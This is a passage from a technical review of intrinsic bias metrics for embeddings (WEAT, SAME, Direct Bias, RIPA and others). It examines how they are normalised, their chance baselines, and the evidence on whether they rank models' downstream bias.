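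In the 2021 version, even the total depends on the order of the directions, because it adds the absolute values of the parts instead of their squares. If two directions are 60° apart, a word that points along one of them scores 1 if that direction comes first and 1.25 if it comes second. The highest possible score is √(1 + sin² θ), where θ is the angle between the directions, so it is 1.32 at 60° and 1.41 at 90°. This maximum depends on the attribute sets, so the score is not magnitude-comparable, although the paper claims to prove that it is. The proof subtracts the lengths of vectors where Pythagoras's theorem requires subtracting the squared lengths. The 2024 version corrects the problem.

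### Direct Bias and the choice of direction

Direct Bias predates both WEAT and SAME. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, distinguished words that refer to a gender by definition, such as *brother*, from words that should be neutral, such as *nurse*. Their score measures how closely the neutral words line up with a gender direction g:

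Direct Bias(T) = mean of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all w in T

The exponent c controls how much small cosines count. A cosine of 0.10 contributes 0.10 when c is 1 but 0.01 when c is 2. When c is 1 and there is a single pair of attribute words whose vectors are scaled to length 1, Direct Bias is identical to SAME.

With several pairs, the two scores use different directions. SAME averages the differences between male and female terms. For Direct Bias, the tester subtracts the midpoint of each pair, such as *man* and *woman*, from both of its vectors and pools the results. The first principal component of the pooled vectors, the direction along which they vary most, is g.

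This method gives the same weight to a difference and its opposite, because variance depends on squares. Schröder and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a two-dimensional example. In a version with simple numbers, the male terms are (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their female partners are (1, −2) and (1, 2). Both pairs differ horizontally by 2 in the same direction and vertically by 4 in opposite directions.

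Averaging cancels the vertical differences, so SAME's bias direction is horizontal. Direct Bias uses the first principal component, which is vertical because the vectors vary more in that direction. It therefore gives the maximum score of 1 to a word at (0, 1), which is on average equally similar to the male and female terms, and a score of 0 to a word at (1, 0), which is as biased towards the female terms as any word can be. Direct Bias is thus magnitude-comparable but not unbiased-trustworthy.

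The example is extreme, but a milder form of the problem occurs in BERT. Schröder and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 25 gender pairs and found that most had little in common. The first principal component mainly reflected two pairs, whose directions differed greatly from the rest. Without those two pairs, the component represented the other 23 better. A comparison between BERT and another model could therefore depend on whether the same two pairs dominate in both.

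Averaging reduces the influence of such outliers, but it can't create a common gender direction where there isn't one. If 25 differences of equal length were all at right angles, their average would have a cosine of only 0.2 with each. SAME could still be computed easily, but its direction would represent each pair poorly. Schröder and colleagues suggest that weak correlations between the pairs may mean one direction is not enough, and that Direct Bias could use several principal components instead.

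The choice of attribute words can reverse a result. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found that WEAT rates *door* as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female than *curtain* when the attribute words are *man* and *woman*. Dividing by the attribute distance wouldn't resolve this, because dividing both scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher.

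### RIPA and the length of a word's vector

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a different correction, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of the word's original vector with a bias direction b of length 1:

RIPA(w) = w · b = ‖w‖ · cos(w, b)

The relational inner product association (RIPA) is the inner product of a target word's vector w and a unit vector b. For one pair of attribute words x and y, b is (x − y) / ‖x − y‖. For several pairs, it is the first principal component of their differences. Like SAME, RIPA removes the length of the difference between the attribute words, but it keeps the length of the target word's vector. It ranges from −‖w‖ to ‖w‖, and its sign gives the direction of the association.

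The reason for keeping the length comes from how some static models learn. GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling, a method for training word2vec, fit dot products between vectors to statistics about how often words occur together. If the fit is perfect, and under some further assumptions about the geometry, skip-gram gives

RIPA(w) = k · log[p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

Here p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x, and k is the same for every target word for a given x and y. The score therefore measures how much more often *nurse*, for example, occurs near *woman* than near *man*. Cosines don't have this interpretation because they discard the vectors' lengths, which tend to increase with a word's frequency.

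Discarding the lengths of the attribute vectors can make a neutral word look biased. Suppose a word has a dot product of 6 with both *he* and *she*, and the vector lengths are 3 for the word, 5 for *he* and 4 for *she*. The word's RIPA is zero. Its cosine is 0.40 with *he* and 0.50 with *she*, so its WEAT score is −0.10. SAME also scores it as female-leaning, because dividing −0.10 by the attribute distance can't produce zero. RIPA and SAME therefore differ in which words they treat as neutral, as well as in how they scale a bias. SAME is unbiased-trustworthy only if "neutral" means having equal cosines.

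Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same objection to Direct Bias. The objection applies to the score as Bolukbasi and colleagues computed it, scaling every vector to length 1 before taking differences. If the tester instead takes the difference between the original vectors of *he* and *she*, the word in this example has a Direct Bias of zero.

RIPA has a meaning in terms of word counts, so unlike cosine scores, it can be compared with the association implied by the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and made this comparison for each word's gender association. For 68 gender-stereotyped words, the average size of the association was 0.253 in the text and 0.450 in the vectors. For 200 neutral words, it was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. They had to estimate two constants to put the text and the vectors on the same scale. A poor estimate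 would change the figures for both groups by a similar factor, so it couldn't easily explain why only the stereotyped words became more gendered.

In reply, Schröder and colleagues argued in 2021 that this definition of bias concerns word counts, and that nobody had shown how the information in a vector's length affects a system's fairness. They also prefer cosine when averaging over many words, because it gives every word the same weight. RIPA gives more weight to words with long vectors, which are often the frequent ones.

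The stronger argument for using cosine to compare models is that, unlike RIPA, it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the vectors. RIPA's interpretation also relies on how GloVe and word2vec are trained, so it doesn't carry over to BERT or GPT-2. RIPA is much better suited to comparing skip-gram vectors with their own training text than to comparing two unrelated models. But the word-frequency objection raised with RIPA still applies to SAME whenever the attribute words in one set are much more common than those in the other.

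### How large is SAME when there is no relation?

The cosine between two unrelated vectors is usually a little above or below zero. SAME averages the absolute values of these cosines, so even a meaningless bias direction gives a score above zero.

The size of the deviations depends on the number of dimensions, D. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the distribution of the cosine between two random vectors, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√D. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same decline with dimension for standardised vectors. For large D the distribution is close to a normal curve, for which the mean absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The expected SAME score for a random direction is therefore about

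√(2 / (πD))

This formula and the figures below are a calculation made here, and neither paper on SAME reports such a baseline.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Expected SAME for a random direction | A SAME score of 0.05 as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 1.1 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 4.0 |

A SAME score of 0.05 is about what a random direction would give in 300 dimensions, but four times what a random direction would give in 4,096. Dividing scores by this random baseline can also reverse the order of two models. If a 300-dimensional model scores 0.06 and a 4,096-dimensional one scores 0.04, the first has the higher SAME score, but its score is only 1.3 times its baseline, while the second model's is 3.2 times.

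The SAME score also tends to rise with the number of groups. Two groups give a one-dimensional bias space, while five give a space of up to four dimensions, in which a random vector has a larger component. In a 768-dimensional model, the expected score of a random vector rises from 0.029 for two groups to about 0.068 for five. A model's SAME score for religion can therefore be higher than its score for gender just because the test compares more religions than genders.

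This problem is smaller for signed averages. The skew score and the difference between the career and family averages are both zero on average across random directions, although any one direction will give a value slightly above or below zero.

One simple correction is to multiply each cosine by √D. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) does this in an image model to give random cosines a variance of about 1. The same scaling would give unrelated words an expected SAME score of 0.80 in any model, but the highest possible score would be √D, or about 17 with 300 dimensions and 64 with 4,096. Multiplying each model's scores by a constant can equalise either the baselines or the maximums across models, but not both.

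Whether a score should depend on what chance would produce is also debatable. The square of a cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the bias direction. A cosine of 0.05 means a share of 0.25 per cent in any model, and this share may be more relevant if a system uses cosines directly. A multiple of the chance baseline shows how unusual the alignment is, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model has learned an association.

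### Baselines from random directions and random words

A tester can also estimate a baseline from the model itself. One way is to compute the target words' SAME score with each of many random directions and compare the results with the real score.

Swinger and colleagues used a similar idea to compute p-values. Their "rotational null hypothesis" holds that names and other words have no systematic alignment. They simulated this by randomly rotating all the name vectors together 10,000 times while leaving the other word vectors in place. Each rotation preserves the angles between names but randomises the angles between names and other words. The p-value is the share of rotations that give an association at least as strong as the one in the original vectors.

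For SAME, random directions would show how much the score varies by chance, but the average score would always be close to √(2/(πD)), where D is the number of dimensions. The angle between a random direction and a word vector has the same distribution wherever the word vector points. This baseline therefore corrects for the number of dimensions but not for anisotropy.

Random word lists can correct for both. The tester randomly draws two lists of ordinary words, the same lengths as A and B, and uses the difference between their average unit vectors in place of the bias direction. Repeating this many times shows how strongly the target words align with arbitrary contrasts in that model. The random words should be about as frequent as the attribute words, because frequency affects cosines.

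The model of a shared direction from the previous section shows why this helps. The shared direction multiplies the target words' cosines with both the bias direction and these random differences by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the mean cosine between random words. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.95 in a 768-dimensional model, the cosine of *salary* with the bias direction falls from 4.3 to 1.0 times the baseline from random directions. The same cosine stays at about 4.3 times the baseline from random words if the rest of each vector is spread evenly over the other dimensions.

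Another way to cancel the shared direction is to divide the word score by the square of the attribute distance. The squared distance equals the difference between the average scores of the male and female terms, so the ratio expresses a word's score as a fraction of that difference. For *salary* it is 0.10 / 0.64 = 0.16 when ρ is 0, and 0.005 / 0.032 = 0.16 when ρ is 0.95. But the ratio's limits are plus and minus 1 divided by the attribute distance, so it is not magnitude-comparable and fails Schröder and colleagues' requirement, even though it handles a shared direction better than SAME does.

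In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) included control lists of neutral words alongside the usual lists for religion, gender and race. They showed that data from a model with no intended bias can easily produce results similar to published ones. They attribute this partly to the usual tests, which average the cosines and treat the averages as individual data points, hiding much of the uncertainty.

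Dividing by a baseline from random words has a drawback similar to that of whitening. If one model's vectors line up more strongly with every kind of contrast, including gender, the division removes that difference. But it preserves a difference specific to gender, which d may not.

### Comparing models through anchor sentences

A more recent method changes how the models represent text before measuring bias. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They represent each sentence by its cosines with 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. Each model computes its own vectors for the anchors, so each cosine refers to the same anchor sentence in both models, even if the original vectors are not comparable.

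The bias score is a group's average distance from negative sentences, such as "This person is unreliable", minus its average distance from positive ones. The change in bias is the fine-tuned model's score minus the original model's. A negative change means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

SAME divides by the attribute distance, but this method has no equivalent step. The difference between a sentence's distances to a positive and a negative sentence can't exceed the distance between those two, so the range of possible scores still depends on how far apart the model places the attribute sentences. A shared direction would also shrink all the differences between the lists of cosines by a factor of 1 − ρ. Comparisons therefore rely on the assumption that fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of sentences, which is more plausible for two versions of one model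 than for two models with different training.

Centring the vectors can change a comparison even between related models. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compares embedding models on a gender-bias score based on the average cosine similarity within 28 professions. Scores ranged from about 0.35 to 0.45 for LaBSE and from 0.58 to 0.78 for E5, a gap that the study attributes to anisotropy. Models trained by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, initially scored lower than their base models. This difference was unstable after centring the vectors or removing the top principal components, and in some cases reversed.

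The table lists what each score divides by and what can still differ between models for reasons other than the bias in question. All the scores except RIPA also use cosines, which remove the effect of the target vectors' lengths.

| Score | Divides by | Range | Keeps the sign? | What still varies between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT word score | Nothing further | Minus to plus the attribute distance | Yes | Attribute distance, shared direction, number of dimensions |
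| WEAT effect size d | Standard deviation of the target words' scores | −2 to 2 | Yes | Spread of the target words' scores |
| SAME, one word and two groups | Attribute distance | −1 to 1 | Yes | Shared direction, number of dimensions |
| SAME, set of words | Attribute distance, or the lengths of the basis directions for several groups | 0 to 1 | No | Shared direction, and a chance baseline that depends on the numbers of dimensions and groups |
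| Skew | Attribute distance | −1 to 1 | Yes | Shared direction, number of dimensions |
| Stereotype | Attribute distance | 0 to 1 | No | Shared direction, and a chance baseline that depends on the number of dimensions |
| Direct Bias | Length of the bias direction | 0 to 1 | No | As for SAME with two groups, and which word pairs dominate the direction |
| RIPA | Length of the bias direction | −‖w‖ to ‖w‖ | Yes | Lengths of the word vectors, and which word pairs dominate the direction |
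| Anchor-sentence score | Nothing further | Depends on the distance between the attribute sentences | Yes | Distance between the attribute sentences, shared direction |

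## Do normalised scores compare models more accurately in experiments?

Dividing word scores by the attribute distance made them somewhat more consistent across BERT models that had learned the same bias. There is much less evidence that it helps compare unrelated models. When researchers used SAME to predict which of two pretrained models was more biased in practice, it did better than WEAT on some tasks and far worse on others. Most of the evidence comes from three studies in which the Bielefeld University group that created SAME tested older models.

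### Training a known bias into BERT

Bias scores are hard to check because nobody knows how biased a model really is. In 2021, Schröder and colleagues avoided this problem by training biases of known size into BERT. They gave each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun and inserted the occupations into 30 templates to make sentences such as "the nurse enjoyed his lunch". They hid the pronouns and fine-tuned BERT to predict them, so it had to learn each occupation's probability.

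Schröder and colleagues drew these probabilities at random from 66 normal distributions. The means ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, so in some versions most occupations leaned towards one gender. The standard deviations ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, so the occupations differed more from one another in some versions than in others. They trained five models on each version, generating new sentences each time, for a total of 330 models. They then had each model fill in the pronouns in 20 new templates, and accepted it only if the R² between its predictions and the training data was above 0.7.

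Five models trained on the same probabilities should get similar bias scores. The researchers computed the standard deviation of each model's word scores across the occupations, then measured how much that standard deviation differed among the five models, as a fraction.

| Score | Average difference between models with the same trained bias |
|---|---|
| Direct Bias | 0.306 |
| WEAT word score | 0.150 |
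| SAME word score | 0.121 |
| Model's own pronoun predictions | 0.096 |

The SAME word score is the WEAT word score divided by the attribute distance, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that distance. The division reduced the average difference between models by about a fifth, from 15 to 12 per cent. Some of the remaining difference was probably real, since the models' own predictions differed by almost 10 per cent. If the attribute distance varied independently of the cosines, it differed by about 9 per cent among the models, because 0.150² ≈ 0.121² + 0.089².

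The effect is modest, and the study gives no margin of error for it. But all 330 models started from the same version of BERT and were trained further for only five passes through a small set of sentences. Models trained separately may differ much more in the distance between their gender terms, and the correction would then matter more.

The test also measures consistency rather than accuracy. A score that was the same for every model would have an average difference of zero but would be useless for comparing them.

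Direct Bias was the least consistent score, even though it also removes the attribute distance. This is probably because it uses the first principal component instead of the average direction. The two directions were on average 11 degrees apart in models where Direct Bias tracked the trained bias about as well as SAME did, and 18 degrees apart in models where it did much worse. Direct Bias also uses absolute values, so its spread is not strictly comparable with that of the signed scores.

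### How well did the scores track the trained bias?

Schröder and colleagues also checked whether the occupations with the highest word scores in a model were those its training data had made most male. Within one model, the WEAT and SAME word scores differ only by a constant factor, so they correlate equally with the trained bias and normalising can't help. R² averaged about 0.4 for both, compared with about 0.1 for Direct Bias.

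The WEAT and SAME figure varied widely from model to model, although every model had passed the pronoun check. In some models, then, the cosines missed much of a bias that clearly affected predictions. Schröder and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the bias in a non-linear way, which a single direction can't capture.

They then compared the models using one score per model for the whole list of occupations. SAME tracked the average strength of the models' pronoun preferences better than the effect size d, and the stereotype score, which is the standard deviation of the cosines, tracked it best. Skew was the only score with a significant relation to the average direction of the preferences, but its R² was just 0.21.

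These results fit the algebra, because d divides by the spread that the stereotype score measures. But the test also put d at a disadvantage. Schröder and colleagues assigned the gender probabilities at random but sorted the occupations into X and Y by real-world stereotypes, so d tested for a pattern that the training had not created. A fairer test would have sorted the occupations by their assigned probabilities.

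Another result overstates SAME's stability, because real words use only a small part of SAME's possible range. When the researchers recomputed the scores on random halves of the occupation list, d changed by an average of 4 per cent of its possible range and SAME by 0.16 per cent. In a model with 768 dimensions, like this version of BERT, a random direction would give a SAME score of about 0.029, and SAME's average change of 0.0016 is about 5 per cent of that.

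### Equally biased models with opposite scores

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues extended the method to five ethnic and four religious groups in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* (2023). They drew 16 sets of random probabilities for 100 occupations and fine-tuned BERT five times on each set. They used many more templates than before, 165 for training and 113 for testing, because earlier work had shown that small changes in wording can alter a bias score. They did not test SAME, but tested Direct Bias and RIPA, which also remove the attribute distance.

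The table shows how strongly each word score correlated with the bias in the training data. SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, handles only two groups.

| Score | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT word score | 0.64 | – | – |
| Direct Bias | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| RIPA | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Model's own predictions | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

For gender, the unnormalised SEAT score did as well as the model's own predictions, and much better than the two normalised scores. Again, normalising can't explain the difference, because it can't change a correlation within one model. The choice of direction is a more likely reason, because Direct Bias and RIPA both use a principal component. Vector length, which only RIPA takes into account, made little difference, as RIPA's correlation with Direct Bias was at least 0.96 for all three attributes.

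Both normalised scores largely failed for ethnicity and religion. Judging by their predictions, the models had learned these biases about as well as the gender bias, so the failure is mainly due to the scores. Schröder and colleagues suggest that a single direction may capture a contrast between two groups better than one between four or five. Religion and ethnicity also had fewer test templates, which made those measurements noisier.

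The study also gives correlations for whole-set scores, but some of these figures are doubtful. For SEAT, Direct Bias and RIPA, the whole-set correlations match the single-word ones to two decimal places for every attribute, although according to the text they are slightly lower. One of the two charts may contain the wrong numbers.

The researchers then compared each word's score across the five models trained on the same probabilities. For gender, SEAT scores differed by an average of 136 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Direct Bias and RIPA and 29 per cent for the models' own predictions. SEAT scores also often changed sign, so the same occupation could lean male in one model and female in another.

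The gap between 136 and 36 per cent exaggerates SEAT's disadvantage. Percentage differences become very large when scores are close to zero, and SEAT's were generally low. Direct Bias also ignores signs, so a change of sign doesn't count against it.

However, dividing by the attribute distance does not change a score's sign, so the changes of sign are a problem for any signed score, including the word score in SAME. Something other than the distance must therefore have caused many of the differences between these equally biased models.

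### Which of two pretrained models is more biased?

*The SAME Score* tests model comparison more directly. Schröder and colleagues measured the bias of pretrained models on three tasks and checked whether each score could be used to identify the more biased of two models.

- **Biographies:** A small classifier used vectors from one of 22 models to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The researchers left the pretrained model itself unchanged. Bias was the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified members of an occupation.
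- **Jigsaw:** A similar classifier labelled online comments as toxic or not. Bias was the gap in correct identifications between comments that mentioned different groups.
- **CrowS-Pairs:** This dataset pairs a stereotypical sentence with a version about another group. Bias was the share of pairs in which a model rated the stereotypical version as more likely. This test used 26 models.

The experiments compared only models whose downstream bias was more than one standard deviation from the average, which is easier than comparing two typical models. The table shows how often each score identified the more biased model in a pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

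| Task | SAME | WEAT | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 66% | 51% | 51% |
| Jigsaw, race | 61% | 59%* | 51% |
| Jigsaw, religion | 89% | 64%* | 36% |
| Jigsaw, gender | 58% | 53% | 57% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 19% | 47%* | 56% |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 83% | 67%* | 83% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 75% | 0% | 50% |

An asterisk marks Swinger and colleagues' version of WEAT for several groups. The other WEAT results use the effect size d.

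Schröder and colleagues conclude that SAME is the best of these scores for ranking models. Its average rank across the eight tests was 1.4, compared with 2.1 for Direct Bias and 2.3 for WEAT. But ranks don't show how well or badly each score did. The percentages average 58.5 for SAME, 55 for WEAT and 48 for Direct Bias, so SAME was only a little better than guessing overall. SAME averaged 68.5 per cent on the four classification tests, compared with 57 for WEAT, but only 48.5 per cent on CrowS-Pairs, where WEAT averaged 53.5.

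The researchers offer an explanation for WEAT's perfect result on gender in CrowS-Pairs. Both d and CrowS-Pairs measure whether a model follows particular stereotypes, whereas SAME and Direct Bias do not measure the direction of a bias. A model that reverses a stereotype would get a low score on CrowS-Pairs and a high one from SAME. This is plausible, but it also implies that WEAT should do well on age, where it was wrong every time. For age, the researchers suggest that the models' predictions may be biased in the opposite direction to their embeddings, but they call this "purely speculative".

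Chance is another possible explanation. The study doesn't give the number of pairs, but the percentages for gender are all close to multiples of one sixth, which would fit a test with only six pairs. Six pairs could come from comparing each of two models with low bias to each of three with high bias. A random ordering of those five models would get every pair right one time in ten, and every pair wrong just as often.

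The classification tests had more variety, but their 66 classifiers came from only 22 models. The researchers trained one classifier on each model's original vectors and one on each of two debiased versions. A score could therefore do well partly because it separates debiased vectors from original ones, which is easier than ranking two unaltered models.

The table also does not isolate the effect of the attribute distance. The effect size d already cancels that distance, so SAME's advantage over d on the biographies must come from other differences between the two scores.

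When Schröder and colleagues included all the models instead of just the extreme ones, they rarely found a significant correlation between a model's overall score and its downstream bias. They had expected this, because the data and the classifier also affect downstream bias. The main exception was religion in CrowS-Pairs, where both SAME and Direct Bias correlated with downstream bias.

The scores did better at comparing occupations within a single model. In most models, the classifier tended to recognise women more often than men in occupations whose biographies leaned female by WEAT or SAME. This held even after the researchers removed names and pronouns from the biographies. Cosines can therefore help identify the occupations a system treats unequally, even when the overall score doesn't show which system is worse.

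The choice of text also affects the score. Switching from bare job titles to biographies changed a model's SAME score by an average of 0.045, more than the 0.029 expected from a random direction in 768 dimensions. A comparison could easily be misleading if a tester used job titles for one model and sentences for the other.

### Do embedding scores predict downstream bias?

The weak correlations are part of a longer dispute. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word2vec and FastText embeddings, then raised or lowered their bias by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They compared the WEAT effect size with gender gaps in hate speech detectors and in coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to.

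Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with bias in downstream tasks across tasks, languages and methods. In coreference resolution, they found a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for FastText. In hate speech detection, they found no overall correlation in English and no positive correlation for gender in Spanish. They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

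Their results also show that the embedding method can reverse the gap in precision between hate speech aimed at men and at women. With FastText vectors trained on unmodified tweets, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men. With word2vec vectors trained on the same kind of data, it was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

One objection is that the WEAT lists and the downstream tests covered different biases. The standard lists compare subjects such as mathematics and art, while WinoBias, the coreference test, uses occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the downstream datasets. They produced 45 embeddings with different levels of bias.

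The correlations between d and bias on WinoBias ranged from −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists, and from 0.83 to 0.91 with matching lists. This is strong evidence that mismatched words can hide a real relation. But matching the words didn't help with hate speech, where the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends directly on which occupation a system links with a pronoun, whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful.

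The high correlations also come from favourable conditions. The researchers used expanded versions of the same lists to raise and lower the bias, so the embeddings differed mainly in the association they measured. Unrelated models differ in many other ways. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference systems had a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

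*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) compares a contextual version of WEAT with a measure of how easily a classifier can extract gender from the vectors, using versions of RoBERTa with different debiasing. In coreference, extractability had an R² of 0.82 with the performance gap, compared with 0.25 for the WEAT version. In predicting occupations, neither measure had much relation to most of the downstream scores.

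The experiment also showed that no score computed from the embedding vectors alone can track every change in downstream bias. One debiasing method, which balanced the numbers of men and women in the training data, reduced the correlation between the classifier's gender gaps and the share of women in each occupation from 0.76 to 0.32. Orgad and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation rose back to 0.70, although the vectors, and therefore any score computed from them alone, had not changed.

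The correlation between extractability and downstream bias depended on measuring both on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation tests with extractability measured on a different dataset, and R² fell to 0.025.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still disagree about how bias in a pretrained model relates to bias in the tasks it is used for, partly because they measure different things. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with weak correlations when researchers fine-tune a model and stronger ones when they prompt it or have it generate text. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies could have missed this relation because they used one metric for the pretrained model and another for the task. Using a single metric for both, it found that biases carry over to prompted models.

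The link is probably most direct in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system uses embeddings to find documents and passes them to a language model. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) measures the bias of a system's components and of the whole system on one scale from −1 to 1, according to which group the documents or answers concern. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites earlier research that found a linear relation between embedding bias and output bias when the system retrieves a single document. This supports the idea that bias in embeddings can affect answers, but it doesn't validate WEAT or SAME, because the scale counts documents instead of comparing cosines with attribute words.

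The best recent evidence on comparing models comes from Jeliński and colleagues' tests of their anchor-sentence method, though these compared only related models. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmless and harmful data, then blended the resulting models to create a range of biases. Across three benchmarks, the change in their score correlated with the change in output bias in 15 of 18 settings, with absolute correlations of up to 0.84. On two of the benchmarks, their score was also better than a SEAT-style score at identifying models whose bias had increased, for all three model families.

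Neither of these scores corrects for the distance between the attribute sets, so the comparison can't show whether normalising would have improved SEAT. The correlation also varied, and was only −0.04 in one setting with Gemma, the smallest model.

Scores can also be normalised using a model's predicted probabilities for words. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) measures how likely a model is to continue a prompt about a target word with each attribute word, relative to the other attribute words. For 398 words, this score correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that the chat version of Mistral-7B generated. It also agreed well with other models' judgements of film reviews.

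These correlations compare words or sentences within one model, so they don't show that a model with a higher score is more biased. Most of the words were also unrelated to social groups. Human ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with Mistral's ratings, which was higher than the score's correlation with them. A score can therefore agree well with a model's output by capturing what words generally mean, and not anything particular to that model.

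Evidence on more recent chat models is less encouraging. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to link Chilean surnames with high or low social status and to score applicants who differed only in surname. The probability Gemini assigned to high status was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its decisions hardly differed. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20.

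With only eight models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on decisions were also close to zero in most of the models, which left little variation to predict. The study measured associations in the models' answers, not their embeddings. It is a good reason not to assume that an association affects decisions, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

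### What a test across unrelated models would need

A better test could extend the 2021 design to several base models. Researchers would fine-tune each model on the same sentences, with the same range of gender probabilities, and use its pronoun predictions to check what it had learned. If a score is comparable across models, two unrelated models with equally strong biases should get similar scores, and a more biased model should get a higher score. The biases added by fine-tuning would need to be strong enough to outweigh those each model already had.

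To find out whether the attribute distance matters, researchers would have to change only that factor. For example, they could compare the difference between the average word scores of X and Y with the same difference divided by the attribute distance. Comparing SAME with d doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because the two scores also differ in other ways. Researchers should also report the distance, calculated from unit vectors, since the published distances for ten models are probably wrong.

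Testing the scores against downstream bias would require matching words and more than one measure of bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audits of the outputs of ten leading models and found that the audits ranked the models differently. A score could therefore appear accurate or inaccurate depending on which audit researchers chose.

The number of models also limits which correlations an experiment can detect. With eight models, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 independent models, and a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Several versions of Llama would not count as independent, so the analysis would have to allow for similarities between models in the same family. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates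 with Downstream Performance* (2025) is a partial precedent. It used a mixed-effects regression, which can allow for such grouping, to relate association-test scores for models of images and text to features such as their training data, but it measured downstream performance rather than downstream bias.

Such a test could include only models whose vectors are available. Developers of the strongest chat models generally don't release internal vectors, so researchers would have to use open-weight models and dedicated embedding models.

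## When does a difference between two models' scores mean something?

A difference between two models' scores is informative if it is larger than the differences that chance, retraining or another reasonable choice of words would produce. Published comparisons rarely include this check. Many support a claim about the sign of an association, for example that career words lean more male than family words in both models, but few support a ranking of the models, and hardly any show how much more biased one model is than another.

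### Effect sizes from data with no bias

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak tested what scores WEAT gives when there is no association to find. They imagined two target sets and two attribute sets of eight words each. They drew the 256 cosines between target and attribute words at random instead of taking them from a model. The draws came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.08, about the spread they had observed among neutral words.

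One random sample had an effect size of 1.27 and a permutation p-value below 0.002, but a plot of its individual cosines showed no clear bias. The difference between the two target sets' cosines with attribute set A had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.061, and the difference for attribute set B was not significant.

They report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 random samples had an effect size, d, at least this extreme. That figure doesn't fit the design they describe. With sixteen target words and no association, d has a standard deviation of about 0.52, so only about 1 per cent of samples should lie beyond 1.27 in either direction. 38 per cent would fit a d of about 0.46. They also picked the sample because it was unusual. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the permutation test produces too many false positives. On data like these, the test should give a p-value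 below 0.05 about one time in twenty, as intended.

The simulation shows that d can be large even when the difference is small compared with the scatter of the individual cosines. This is because d divides by the standard deviation of the word scores, and each word score averages over the attribute words, which cancels some of that scatter. The standard deviation is 0.08 for the cosines and 0.04 for the word scores.

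Longer attribute lists average out more of the random variation in word scores, which raises d. Suppose the average word scores of X and Y differ by 0.04, and the cosines otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then d is about 0.89 with eight words in each attribute set and 1.32 with 25. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different values of d simply because one used longer lists.

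Comparing two p-values is also a poor way to compare two models. With sixteen target words, a d of 0.90 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, and a d of 0.80 has one of about 0.06. A paper could report bias in the first model and none in the second, although chance alone often produces gaps much larger than 0.10. The tester has to test the difference between the two scores directly.

### Modelling the individual cosines

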